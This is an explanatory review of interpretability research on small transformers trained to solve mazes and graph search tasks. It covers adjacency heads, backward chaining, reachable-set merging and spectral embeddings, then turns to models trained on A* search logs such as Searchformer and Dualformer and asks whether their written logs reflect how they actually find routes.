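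### More connections than Stan can read

In the version of their paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Spies and colleagues report that models can reason about mazes with more active features than they encountered in training, although they fail when the same mazes are given as text. The evidence comes from Stan, which fails when the prompt lists one connection too many but sometimes takes the extra connection when the prompt is of a familiar length and an edit supplies the connection instead. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), a later study of language models on mazes, repeats the claim in its summary of earlier work.

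The result shows that Stan's trouble with longer lists isn't simply an inability to handle another connection in its later layers. But the two conditions differ in length as well as in the number of connections. Adding a connection to the text moves the rest of the prompt four positions later, where Stan's position vectors are poorly suited to their new role, while an edit leaves every token in place. The contrast therefore mainly shows that position limits Stan, which is also how Spies and colleagues explain it.

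It is less certain that Stan reasons about the whole enlarged maze. Each edit adds only one connection, and Stan needs only the connections along the new route to write the correct path. That route is shorter than the original, so it uses fewer connections. Stan could fail to represent several connections elsewhere in the maze and still pass the test. Adding two, three or four connections at once would show whether Stan can handle far more connections than its training mazes had.

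The edited activations are also unnatural, so the result may have a different explanation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common editing methods, including SAEs, often move activations outside the range that a network produces by itself. Such changes can be harmless if later layers ignore them. But they can also activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, and the output may still match what the researchers predicted. In Stan, 24 semicolons that all point to the same connection might override the normal process for choosing the next cell. The edit would then show that the feature can steer Stan, but not how Stan solves ordinary mazes.

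No other group appears to have repeated the maze edits, but the claim about Stan would be easy to test without editing its features. Researchers could add the extra connection to the text and give its four tokens the same position vectors as an earlier connection, so that all later tokens keep their usual positions. If Stan then solved the maze, that would mean its later layers can handle an extra connection when it is represented in the normal form.

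## How does the model get from connections to a route?

The edits to Stan and Terry show that their later layers use the connections stored at the semicolons, but not how. At a fork, the model must determine which branch leads to the target in a single pass through its layers.

Researchers have learned little about this step from the maze studies. The best evidence comes from the two models from 2023, and most of it concerns how they follow a path rather than how they choose one. Researchers who trained transformers on other kinds of graph have learned more, and they describe three quite different algorithms.

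### The adjacency head

To find heads that matter for a prediction, Ivanitskiy and colleagues used direct logit attribution. This method scores each head by how much its output favours the correct next token. The score is the average of

LN(R(p)) · (E(c) − r(c))

over many pairs of a prompt p and its correct next token c. R(p) is what the head adds at the last token of the prompt, and LN rescales it as the model would. E(c) is the vector for the correct token, and r(c) is the average vector of all the other tokens.

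The paper describes this choice of r(c) as unusual, and it affects what a high score means. Suppose the path has reached the fork at (1,2) in the 3×3 maze from the first section, and a head adds one unit to the scores of all three connected cells, (1,1), (0,2) and (2,2). With 60 tokens in the vocabulary, its contribution towards the correct cell, (2,2), is 1 − 2/59, or about 0.97. A head that added one unit to (2,2) alone would contribute 1. The method therefore finds heads that narrow down the next cell, but it barely distinguishes them from heads that choose the route.

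In hallway, the method pointed to head 3 in layer 5, the last of the six layers counting from zero. On 200 examples in which the model had to continue a partial path, this head put most of its attention on cells one step away through the maze. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call it an adjacency head. It is stricter than the lattice-adjacency heads predicted earlier in the project, which would ignore walls.

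Some attention still goes to neighbours behind walls, and the order of the tokens may be one reason, though this mechanism is only a guess. In `(1,2) <--> (0,2) ;`, the token (0,2) comes second, so earlier layers can mark it as the partner of (1,2). The token (1,2) comes first, so it can't carry any information about its partner. When the path is at (0,2), a head can identify (1,2) as a grid neighbour from the token itself, but it needs information from elsewhere to determine that the two cells are connected.

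Head 0 in layer 5, one of two other heads that stood out, attends to earlier occurrences of the current cell, mainly the one in the part of the prompt that names the target. The current cell occurs there only when it is the target, so the head may help the model detect that the path has arrived. It can't be the first step of the "adjacency circuit" that the team had expected, which would find the current cell in the list of connections, because the adjacency head is in the same layer and can't use its output.

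Head 2 in layer 1 attends to the marker that closes the target, regardless of which token the model is predicting. Ivanitskiy and colleagues suggest that this head is part of a reversed induction head. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. Here, a later head would find the marker and copy the token before it, which is the target. The model could then use the target to choose a direction at a fork. However, nobody has identified the later head, and a head can also attend to a marker when there is no useful information for it to copy.

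All this evidence is correlational, as the authors point out. They planned to switch the heads off and check whether the model's paths got worse, but no such experiment seems to have appeared. The attribution also used mazes without forks, where the adjacency head probably helps hallway stay in the corridor, a much simpler task than finding a route.

### Neighbours in the tuned lens

For jirpy, Ivanitskiy and colleagues used a different method, the tuned lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The simplest method of this kind, the logit lens, treats the intermediate vector as if it were the final one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) shows that the logit lens is unreliable. In one example from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, it produced nothing interpretable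 before layer 21.

The tuned lens first translates the vector:

ĥ = h + Wh + b

Each layer has its own W and b, trained to make the resulting prediction match the model's final one as closely as possible. In *LatentLens* (2026), a study of how language models process images, this translation did worse than the logit lens for three of the four models and improved on it by at most 1.8 percentage points.

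Ivanitskiy and colleagues applied the lens to the path cells of 50 rollouts. At each layer, they added up the probability on all grid neighbours of the current cell and, separately, on the connected ones. After the first layer, the lens already predicted fairly well whether the next token would be a cell. Connected neighbours gained probability relative to the others after layer 2, which is also where the wall probes worked best, and the difference grew gradually in later layers.

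The comparison between the two kinds of neighbour implies that jirpy has begun to use the list by this stage, since which neighbours are connected depends on the list. A high probability on grid neighbours alone would not show this, because the lens could learn the layout of the grid from the identity of the current cell.

But (0,2) and (2,2) are both connected to (1,2), so this measurement can't show when jirpy selects one over the other. Researchers could find out by applying the same method at forks and comparing the probabilities of the correct and wrong branches at each layer. If the correct branch became more probable than the wrong one gradually across layers, that would suggest a search that extends step by step.

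Nobody has found both a clear linear map and an adjacency head in the same network. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the map in jirpy, which builds it by layer 2, and the adjacency head in hallway, which has no clear linear map. They suggest that such heads may be behind the later refinement, but they don't show one in jirpy, so there is no direct evidence that adjacency heads read jirpy's map.

### Climbing back from the goal

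Brinkmann and colleagues give the most complete account of how a transformer finds a path. Their tree model has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters, about as many as hallway. It receives the edges of a binary tree, a goal at the end of a branch, and the root, and writes the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, a tiny fraction of those possible, it solved 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

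The first layer joins the two nodes of each edge and copies the goal to the last token of the prompt. The model then works backwards from the goal. In the next layer, the attention head finds the edge that leads to the goal and copies the node at the other end, its parent. The head after that finds the parent's parent, and so on. These heads are called deduction heads, and the whole procedure is called backward chaining.

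One of their own examples has the root 9 and the goal 11:

```
9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11
9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2
```

The only decision is at the root, between 1 and 7. The first layer copies 11 to the last token, and the next five could add 10, 12, 6, 0 and 15. Six layers can therefore get no further than 15, which is four steps from the root.

For such cases the model has a way to join shorter chains. Some tokens near the end of the edge list, such as commas, hold nothing that the model still needs, and it uses them as working memory. Each of these register tokens picks a node and climbs from there, before the model has even read the goal. Suppose that after four layers one register holds 6, 0, 15 and 13, and another holds 13, 5, 1 and 9. The last token holds 11, 10, 12 and 6. The final two layers can then connect all three through the shared nodes 6 and 13, and the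 answer is 1. (The choice of starting nodes is invented, but the mechanism is the one that Brinkmann and colleagues describe.)

The model also has a cruder fallback. The last two heads raise the score of each child of the current node unless that child is a leaf, meaning it has no children of its own. This doesn't help the model choose between 1 and 7, since both have children, but it often rules out a short branch.

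The evidence is much stronger than for the adjacency head. If the head in layer 4 writes the node three steps above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place. Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps for every layer and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

recovered = (L_swapped − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

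where L is the loss and L_random belongs to a model that guesses evenly. For paths of up to five steps, they recovered close to 100%. On longer paths, the account still fitted the first four layers but failed for the last two, as it should if these do something else.

Replacing the contents of the registers had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little effect on paths of five, and a clear effect on longer ones. The team analysed only prompts that list the edges in order from the leaves to the root, which is a weakness because lists of maze edges are normally shuffled. They did train the model on shuffled lists and saw signs of similar behaviour there.

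With backward chaining in the 3×3 maze, when the path reaches (1,2), the first layer would copy the target, (2,0), to the current token. The next layer would find (2,1), and the layer after that would find (2,2), which is connected to (1,2) and so is the next cell in the path. Probes at the current token should then find one more cell of the route in each layer, starting with the target.

Backward chaining is harder in a maze than in a tree with directed edges. Every node in Brinkmann's trees has a single parent, so a chain climbing from the goal has only one node to move to at each step. Maze connections have no direction, so from (2,1) a deduction head would find both (2,2) and the target, which the chain had just left. At a fork, the chain would have to follow several branches at once. Unless the model first worked out which way each connection leads, backward chaining would become a search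 spreading out from the target in all directions.

The fallback carries over more easily. The cell (0,2) occurs only once in the adjacency list, so it is a dead end, and it isn't the target. A model that avoids dead ends would get the only decision in this maze right without finding a route. A test for route finding therefore needs forks where the wrong branch continues for several cells.

Other kinds of network do search backwards on grids. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a recurrent network that extends plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports backward planning in a Sokoban agent. These networks can repeat the same step many times, whereas a maze transformer has to fit any search it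 does between two tokens into six or twelve layers. A transformer can get around this limit by writing out each step. According to *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), even one layer can then climb from the goal to the root of a tree.

### Merging reachable sets

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) found an algorithm that covers long distances in fewer layers. They trained six-layer transformers on directed graphs without cycles, with up to 41 vertices. The model gets the edges, a start and a goal, and predicts only the next vertex on the route to the goal.

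In this algorithm, the token for each vertex holds a set of vertices that can be reached from it. At every layer, all the tokens update at the same time. Each one finds the token of a vertex at the edge of its set and adds that token's set to its own. If the sets cover one step at first, they can cover two steps after the next layer, then four, then eight.

In the tree above, vertex 1 is eight steps from the goal, vertex 11. Its set could start with 5, then gain 13 in the second round, 15 and 0 in the third, and 6, 12, 10 and 11 in the fourth. The set for vertex 7 never includes 11, because no edge leads back to the root. Four rounds are therefore enough to choose between 1 and 7, whereas a single backward chain would need eight steps.

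To detect this, Saparov and colleagues developed a method that reconstructs the computation for one input at a time. They changed each attention weight to see whether it mattered for the prediction. For each weight that did, they changed parts of the input to find out what information it depended on. Finally, they checked whether an unbroken series of merges ran from the vertices of the path to the answer. They did this for 2,000 inputs, and in the successful models, merging accounted for almost all the inputs they tested. The method rarely found merging in an untrained network, so it doesn't simply find merges everywhere.

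However, it sets aside operations that don't fit, and the authors accept that the models may also use other algorithms or heuristics. The merges were also often smaller than they could have been. The models had more layers than they needed, so training didn't require them to double the sets every time. This may be why a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 steps but no more.

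An undirected maze creates a problem here that the authors didn't face. Every cell in a spanning tree is reachable from every other, so a large enough set contains the target whichever branch it belongs to. At the fork in the 3×3 maze, the sets would grow as follows:

| Steps covered | From (2,2) | From (0,2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no target | no target |
| 2 | target | no target |
| 4 | target | target |

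After four steps, the set for (0,2) also includes the target, which it reaches through the fork. In any spanning tree, the wrong neighbour is two steps further from the target than the right one. If the right neighbour is d steps from the target, only sets that cover d or d + 1 steps include the target for the right neighbour but not for the wrong one. Sets that cover 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps therefore distinguish the neighbours when d = 4 but not when d = 5.

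A model could get round this by using merges of uneven size or by recording when the target first appeared. It could also store a set for each direction of a connection, containing only the cells beyond it. The semicolons would be a natural place for such sets, since the connections are already there.

The other obstacle is the order of the tokens. In Saparov's models, every token can attend to every other, so each set can use the whole graph. In the maze models, a semicolon can use only the connections listed before it. Only eight tokens lie between the last semicolon and the first cell of the path, so few tokens could hold complete sets. Partial sets along the list could still reduce the computation left for the final tokens, much as the registers do in Brinkmann's model.

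If a maze model uses merging, probes at the semicolons should detect increasingly distant cells in later layers, and those cells should depend on the maze. Spies and colleagues analysed only the residual stream after the first layer, but they trained sparse autoencoders on later layers of Terry to choose their settings, so those layers would be a practical place to start.

### Distances between connections

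Cohen and colleagues trained two-layer models to find shortest paths on undirected graphs with up to ten nodes. These graphs are closer to mazes, although they are small and can contain many loops. Two layers are too few to follow a path step by step, yet the models solved 99.42% of the test problems. Cohen and colleagues propose that the models compare distances in a kind of map of the edges.

The map is based on the line graph, which has one node for each edge of the original graph and links two of them if the edges share a node. For a maze, its nodes are the connections. If A records which connections share a cell and D records how many others each one touches, the normalised Laplacian is

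L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

Each eigenvector of L gives every connection a number. For the eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues, connections that are close together in the maze tend to get similar numbers. A few of these eigenvectors give each connection its coordinates in space, called its spectral embedding.

To choose the next step, the algorithm takes all edges at the current node and all edges at the target. It picks the edge at the current node that is nearest to any of the target's edges, and follows it. For the 3×3 maze, the first eigenvector works out as follows:

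| Connection | Value |
|---|---|
| (1,0)–(0,0) | 0.46 |
| (0,0)–(0,1) | 0.56 |
| (0,1)–(1,1) | 0.31 |
| (1,1)–(1,2) | −0.03 |
| (1,2)–(0,2) | −0.15 |
| (1,2)–(2,2) | −0.28 |
| (2,2)–(2,1) | −0.41 |
| (2,1)–(2,0) | −0.34 |

The target's only connection has the value −0.34. At the fork, the connection to (2,2) differs from the target's value by 0.06, the one to (0,2) by 0.19, and the one back to (1,1) by 0.31, so the rule correctly selects (2,2). With this eigenvector alone, though, the route would turn back at (0,0) and at (2,2), because the values reverse direction slightly at both ends of the maze. Preventing this requires either more eigenvectors or a rule against returning to the previous cell.

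The models seem to have something like that rule. Their second-layer head for edges at the current node gives less attention to the edge the path has just used. In the model with four heads, this head gave its relevant edges an average of 0.75 of their maximum attention, and the head for the target's edges gave its relevant edges an average of 0.87. Both heads gave other edges less than 0.04.

The evidence for the map itself is a correlation. Cohen and colleagues reduced the vectors at the edge markers after the first layer to four dimensions, and the distances between the reduced vectors had a correlation of 0.92 with distances in the spectral embedding. The algorithm, run as an ordinary program, solved 99.32% of the test set, almost the same share as the transformer. That figure somewhat overstates the algorithm's performance, because the number of eigenvectors varied from graph to graph.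 One eigenvector was enough for about 80% of the graphs.

There may be a simpler reason for the correlation. Suppose the first layer only adds up the vectors of an edge's two nodes, as Stan's connectivity heads roughly do for cells. If the node vectors are at right angles and of length 1, the dot product of two edge vectors equals the number of nodes they share. For all edges together, this gives the matrix

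2I + A

where A is the same matrix as above. Reducing the vectors to a few dimensions picks out the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, after subtracting the average, and these are closely related to the ones in the spectral embedding. So the correlation could arise from the gathering of nodes alone, even if the model never used the distances to find its way.

One result does suggest that the model uses more than a plain sum of node vectors. A model would need at least 45 dimensions to represent the full embedding of a graph with 45 edges, and Cohen and colleagues predicted that narrower models would fail. A model with 32 dimensions did fail, while one with 64 succeeded. The 32-dimensional model also learned the task when the graphs had at most 25 edges, but not at 35. A plain sum shouldn't need so many dimensions, but graphs with more edges may also be harder for a narrow model in other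 ways.

In Stan, the correlation would probably appear at the semicolons after the first layer for the same simple reason, so finding it there would prove little. A better test would be to move a connection's vector closer to the target's along the leading directions and see whether the path turns towards that connection. The method also predicts two heads at each path cell, one attending to connections at the current cell and the other to connections at the target. Hallway's adjacency head is a little like the first, but it attends to cells rather than connections. Nobody has reported the second.

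### How far can six layers see?

Depth limits how far the first two algorithms can reach. A single backward chain covers one step fewer than the number of layers. Merging is faster, and some theoretical results show how much faster it could be. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* constructs a k-layer transformer that checks whether a branch leads to the target within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps of the current node. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can identify which nodes are connected if no two connected nodes are more than 3^L steps apart.

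| Method | 6 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| One backward chain | 5 steps | 11 steps |
| Look-ahead construction | 9 steps | 513 steps |
| Connectivity in a simplified transformer | 729 steps | 531,441 steps |

The longest possible route has 24 steps in a 5×5 maze and 35 in a 6×6 maze. Stan and Terry have six layers and jirpy has twelve, so a single chain would be too short for many routes in all three models. Merging could cover any of these routes in jirpy. The model's width is the main limit on the spectral method, and 512 dimensions are plenty for the 24 connections of a full 5×5 maze.

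These are limits on what a network could compute, and training may produce a different method. Ye and colleagues show that a model learns the proper algorithm when trained on graphs within its capacity, but learns a shortcut based on how many edges each node has when the graphs exceed it. In a maze, the equivalent shortcut would be to prefer cells with more connections, which again helps avoid dead ends. Saparov and colleagues found that larger graphs made their task harder to learn, and that adding parameters didn't help.

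The maze models' accuracy doesn't show which method they use, even though Stan solves nearly all its mazes with six layers. The relevant measure is how far the model has to look ahead at each fork, which may be a short distance even on a long route. Saparov and colleagues define this lookahead as the distance to the goal or the length of the longest wrong branch, whichever is smaller. It is 1 at the fork in the 3×3 maze, because the wrong branch ends immediately, and 6 in the tree with the root 9.

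Measuring accuracy on forks grouped by lookahead would be a simple way to compare the algorithms in Stan or Terry. If the models relied on a single backward chain, accuracy should fall sharply once the lookahead exceeds five steps. With merging, accuracy should stay high at longer lookaheads.

No one appears to have tested whether a maze transformer uses any of the three algorithms. Spies and colleagues cite Brinkmann's work but analyze only the stored connections. More recent causal studies of maze solvers have examined recursive networks. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) replaces parts of such a network's hidden state to separate local effects from broader ones. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that a network of this type nearly always finds the solution to a 30×30 maze very early in its run.

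Comparing mistakes could also help, and it doesn't require looking inside the model. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) tested whether a recurrent network for images of mazes behaves like dead-end filling, an algorithm that repeatedly blocks every dead end except the start and the goal until only the route is left. The algorithm always works on spanning trees but can fail when there are loops. Across 143,000 mazes, the network gave the same answer as the algorithm 98.8% of the time, including the same wrong answers when the algorithm failed. Dead-end filling is a fourth candidate for the maze transformers, and a good first test would be a set of mazes on which the four methods make different mistakes.

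## What does a model gain from training on A* search logs?

A transformer that writes only the path has to do any searching inside its layers. It could instead write out the search first, then use that text to produce the path. In 2024, Lehnert and colleagues trained transformers to do this on logs of A*, the shortest-path algorithm that the maze-dataset library uses to solve its mazes. They used blocked-cell mazes, in which a wall is a cell that the path can't enter.

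### How A* finds a path

A* keeps two sets of cells. The frontier holds cells that it has found but not yet explored, and the closed set holds cells that it has explored. Each cell n also has two numbers. The cost g(n) is the number of steps from the start along the best route found so far. The heuristic h(n) estimates how many steps remain, and in these mazes it is the distance to the goal if there were no walls:

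h(n) = |x − x_goal| + |y − y_goal|

At first, the frontier contains only the start. A* repeatedly takes the frontier cell with the lowest g + h, moves it to the closed set and checks its open neighbours. Each neighbour joins the frontier with a g value one higher than that of the cell just closed, unless A* has already found a route to it that is at least as short. The search ends when A* closes the goal. A* then recovers the path by tracing back from the goal, going from each cell to the one it was reached from.

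Walls can make a route longer but never shorter, so h never overestimates the remaining distance. A* therefore can't close the goal while a shorter route through the frontier remains. The heuristic also reduces the search, because cells that lead away from the goal have higher sums and often don't need to be explored.

### A log, line by line

Lehnert and colleagues illustrate their format with the 3×3 maze whose 14-token prompt appeared in the first section: "start 0 2", "goal 1 0", "wall 1 2" and "wall 2 0". The first number is the column here and the second is the row. With row 0 at the top, the maze looks like this:

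```
        x=0      x=1      x=2
y=0     open     goal     wall
y=1     open     open     open
y=2     start    wall     open
```

In the log, "create" adds a cell to the frontier and "close" moves it to the closed set. The cell's coordinates are followed by two cost tokens, g then h, each prefixed with "c" to distinguish it from a coordinate.

| Log line | g + h | What the model needs to know |
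|---|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | 3 | where the start is and how far away the goal is |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | 3 | that the frontier has no other cell |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | 3 | that (0,1) is open and (1,2) is a wall |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | 3 | that (0,1) is now the only frontier cell |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | 3 | that (0,0) is open and new |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | 3 | that (1,1) is also open and new, but (0,2) is already closed |
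| close 0 0 c2 c1 | 3 | that no frontier cell has a lower sum |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | 3 | that (1,0) is open and new, but (0,1) is already closed |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | 3 | that this cell is the goal, so the search is over |

The path follows as "plan 0 2", "plan 0 1", "plan 0 0" and "plan 1 0". It takes 12 tokens, and the log takes 45.

The log changes what the model has to represent internally, because the model can look up the frontier, the closed set and all the costs in the text. To write the next "create" lines, it needs to know the walls around one cell, which it can find by checking up to four neighbours against the list in the prompt. It could write a perfect log without representing the whole maze at once. Choosing the next cell to close is harder, because the cell with the lowest sum may have been created hundreds of lines earlier.

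The model also can't simply copy the final path from the log, because the log doesn't record which cell each new cell was reached from. In this example, (0,0) and (1,1) both have a cost of 2, and the only sign that the goal was reached from (0,0) is that "create 1 0" comes directly after "close 0 0". On a long route, the model has to make many such links backwards from the goal, even though it writes the path forwards. It might build up the route while it writes the log, since it can use the preceding "close" line when it writes each "create" line, but nobody has tested this.

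### Mazes with and without the log

Lehnert and colleagues compared solution-only models, which learned to write the path straight after the prompt, with search-augmented models, which learned to write the search log and then the path. Both have an encoder for the prompt and a decoder for the answer, with rotary position encodings. The team trained models with 15, 46 and 175 million parameters on varying numbers of mazes and repeated most experiments five times. None of the test mazes appeared in the training data.

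The search logs came from two versions of A*. The deterministic version always breaks ties the same way, so each maze has one correct log and one correct path. The other version breaks ties at random and explores neighbours in random order. In the 3×3 maze, for example, (0,0) and (1,1) are tied after the first two cells are closed. A search that closes (1,1) first also creates (2,1), and it can return the other shortest path, through (1,1).

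With the deterministic logs, an answer counted as correct only if every token matched the output of A*. For more than 90% of the test mazes, the search-augmented models wrote sequences thousands of tokens long without an error. If a sequence has 2,000 tokens and errors are independent, this requires at most about one error per 19,000 tokens. A misread wall would usually add a line to the log or leave one out, so the models must have read the walls near the search almost perfectly. This success rate doesn't hold for every maze size and training set, though. In the comparison by Nolte and colleagues, the largest of these models solved only about 70% of 30×30 mazes, fewer than MLM-U solved without training on logs.

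Most search-augmented models did better than the solution-only models, even though their answers were about ten times as long. The gap was largest with 100,000 training mazes or fewer, where the smallest search-augmented model clearly beat the largest solution-only one. When data was scarce, adding parameters did little to improve the solution-only models, but with enough data they caught up with the weakest search-augmented model.

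The results for random tie-breaking were similar. The team sampled 64 answers per maze and counted the maze as solved if any of them contained a shortest path, which is a much more lenient test. For the search-augmented models, model size mattered only with the smallest training set, 50,000 mazes. As the mazes grew, the solution-only models got worse much faster than the search-augmented models did.

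Lehnert and colleagues attribute the advantage to the extra computation that a log allows. A solution-only model has to learn direct correlations between prompts and paths, many of which may be spurious, whereas a search-augmented model can work through each maze. This is plausible, but the logs also provide far more training signal, because each maze comes with hundreds or thousands of extra tokens to predict, nearly all of which depend on the walls. All the maze models trained for the same number of steps, so the search-augmented ones processed many more tokens. Although they needed fewer mazes, they did not necessarily need less data or computing power.

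### Shorter logs by bootstrapping

Lehnert and colleagues warn that the length of A* logs may grow exponentially with the length of the path. To shorten the logs, they used search dynamics bootstrapping on Sokoban, the box-pushing game. They began with a model trained on logs in which A* broke ties randomly, so that it would produce varied logs for the same puzzle. For every training puzzle, they sampled 32 answers from the model and picked the shortest one with an optimal solution. If this was shorter than the original A* answer, they used it as the training example instead. They then trained the model for another 10,000 steps on the new data and repeated the process twice.

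The resulting model, which has 45 million parameters, is called Searchformer. The model solved 90.8% of 200 unseen puzzles optimally before bootstrapping and 93.7% after three rounds. By then, its logs were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A* on puzzles it solved optimally. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came in the first round, but the logs got shorter in all three.

Lehnert and colleagues conclude that Searchformer has found a more efficient way to search. Its logs may be shorter partly because it breaks ties well. In the 3×3 maze, a search that closes (0,0) and then the goal takes 45 tokens, but one that closes (1,1) along the way takes 50 or 55. A model that learned to choose the right cell would write shorter logs and still follow A* exactly. But bootstrapping checks only the final solution, so it also rewards a model for leaving out lines. A shorter log may therefore mean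 that the model does more of the search internally, or just that it writes down less of it. Researchers would have to check the logged steps to find out which, as *Beyond Semantics* (2025) does for maze logs.

### Training on incomplete logs

Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Dualformer*, removed parts of the logs deliberately. They used the same kind of maze and a 15-million-parameter model, and each time a maze came up in training, the software randomly chose how much of its log to keep. Three lines from the 3×3 example show the options:

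```
complete   create 0 0 c2 c1   create 1 1 c2 c1   close 0 0 c2 c1
level 1    create 0 0 c2 c1   create 1 1 c2 c1
level 2    create 0 0         create 1 1
level 3    create 0 0
level 4    (no log)
```

Level 1 removes all "close" lines, level 2 also removes the costs, and level 3 also removes a random 30% of the "create" lines. Training used complete logs 45% of the time, each of levels 1 to 3 a sixth of the time, and no log 5% of the time.

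The first token after the prompt controls what the finished model does. If researchers supply "plan", it writes the path immediately, which Su and colleagues call fast mode. If they supply "create", it writes a log first, which is slow mode. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 unseen mazes for which at least one of 64 answers was a shortest path:

| Maze | Solution-only | Dualformer, fast | Complete logs | Dualformer, slow |
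|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15×15 | 72.0 | 91.8 | 94.6 | 99.6 |
| 20×20 | 56.3 | 90.9 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| 25×25 | 39.7 | 83.9 | 95.2 | 99.9 |
| 30×30 | 30.0 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 97.6 |

Either the 99.9 figure is slightly wrong, or the paper's figure of 99.7% for mazes solved by any correct path is too low.

The most informative comparison is between the two models that write no log. They have the same size and architecture and trained on the same number of mazes, yet on 30×30 mazes Dualformer finds a shortest path in 80.0% of cases and the solution-only model in 30.0%. Dualformer doesn't write out a search here, so much of the benefit of the logs must come from what it learns in training. Perhaps predicting the logs teaches it to identify walls correctly, which also helps when it writes the path directly.

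The size of this gap is uncertain because of the scoring. In 64 attempts at a 30×30 maze, Dualformer's fast mode produces about 18 different correct paths on average, and the solution-only model fewer than two, so Dualformer gets many more chances to find a shortest path. The gap remains if three of the 64 answers have to be optimal (66.0% against 26.0%), but this still doesn't measure the accuracy of a single answer. Su and colleagues also report a score they describe as an average over individual answers, but fast mode's 0.906 on 30×30 mazes is too high to be one, since only 85.7% of those mazes had three or more correct answers.

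Dualformer's slow mode beats the model trained on complete logs, and its logs average 854 tokens instead of 1,538 on 30×30 mazes. Mixing complete logs with bare solutions doesn't work as well, whatever the proportions, so training on partly deleted logs must help. Removing only the "close" lines raises accuracy on 30×30 mazes to 97.5%. These lines mostly repeat information in the "create" lines, but they also record the order in which the search explores the cells.

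In one 15×15 example, the slow mode writes a log with costs but no "close" lines. It lists 46 cells before it reaches the goal, which is 16 steps from the start. Cell (5,13) appears twice, first with a cost of 9 and later with a cost of 7, after the search finds a shorter path to it. A* requires this kind of correction, so the model evidently does more than list nearby open cells.

If researchers supply neither token, Dualformer chooses a mode itself. Among its correct answers, the share with a log rises with the size of the maze and the number of walls. Su and colleagues mention two possible explanations. The model may write logs more often for harder mazes, or its answers without a log may more often be wrong on those mazes and so not be counted.

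The search a model learns from A* logs can fail on mazes with wall densities outside its training range. Su and colleagues trained a Dualformer on 20×20 mazes in which 30 to 50% of the cells were walls, then tested it in slow mode on 50 mazes at each of several wall densities. It found a shortest path in 97 to 100% of mazes within the training range and 68% at a density of 60%, but it solved none at 10 or 20%. Ordinary A* would easily solve such open mazes. Su and colleagues suspect that the model failed on them because the prompts were too short, since mazes with fewer walls take fewer tokens to describe.

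The paper's test on rectangular mazes makes the prompt-length explanation less convincing. A 20×10 maze with 40% walls has 80 blocked cells, the same number as a 20×20 maze with 20% walls, and the model solved all of the 20×10 mazes optimally. Unless those prompts listed the missing half of the grid as walls, length alone can't be the reason.

### Several search strategies in one model

Cai and colleagues had already combined depth-first search with shortest paths in one model. In *Library of Layers (LoL)* (November 2026), Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues trained a single 360-million-parameter model on five strategies: A*, breadth-first search, depth-first search, search from both ends and dead-end filling. They used 7.2 million loop-free 8×8 mazes, each with one log per strategy. The logs list only the cells visited, so the strategies differ only in the order of the cells.

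Unlike depth-first search, breadth-first search explores cells in the order it finds them. In the spanning-tree maze from the first section, both would follow the corridor from (1,0) to the fork at (1,2). A depth-first search that turned down to (2,2) would then continue to the target, whereas a breadth-first search would visit both (2,2) and the dead end at (0,2) before going any further.

The model has a small component, the router, that picks each next layer from a shared collection, whereas an ordinary transformer applies its layers in a fixed order. The router makes 16 such choices for each stretch of text, between four fixed layers at the start and four at the end. During training, only the router received a label identifying the strategy.

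Rahmani and colleagues then worked out the typical sequence of layers for each strategy. In new mazes, they replaced the label with a neutral filler and forced the model to use one of these sequences. It wrote the corresponding strategy's log nearly 100% of the time. The order of the layers therefore controls the order in which the model explores cells. This evidence is causal, unlike most of the evidence about route finding in Stan, Terry and jirpy. The result is partly a product of the design, because the label reached only the router and so could affect the log only through the choice of layers. The experiment doesn't show how the layers represent the maze or determine which cell comes next.

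No published study appears to have probed a model trained on search logs for walls, the frontier or costs. Repeating the wall probes that Ivanitskiy and colleagues used on jirpy would not be enough, because the prompt already lists the walls and the model writes the costs in its log. A better test would be to probe Dualformer in fast mode, when it writes no log, for a cell's true distance to the goal around the walls, which neither the prompt nor the path contains. If a probe could read that distance more accurately from Dualformer than from a solution-only model of the same size, this would suggest that Dualformer had learned from the logs to do part of the search internally.

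## Do the search steps a model writes show how it solves the maze?

A model trained on A* logs writes out what looks like a search, followed by a path. The log may not record how the model found the path. This is almost impossible to check with ordinary language models, because their written reasoning is free-form English, but every line of an A* log is either a legal step on the given maze or an error. In *Beyond Semantics*, first posted in May 2025 and revised in 2026, Valmeekam, Palod, Stechly and colleagues used this fact to test how closely the log, which they call a trace, is connected to the path, which they call a plan.

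The transformer has about 380 million parameters. It uses the architecture of Qwen2.5, a small language model, but its vocabulary was cut to 944 tokens and its weights started out random, so it learned only from mazes. The main models trained on 500,000 blocked-cell mazes on 30×30 grids. Most of these experiments generated mazes with Wilson's algorithm, which sends random walks out from unvisited cells until they meet the maze built so far and erases any loops they make. This method makes every possible loop-free maze equally likely.

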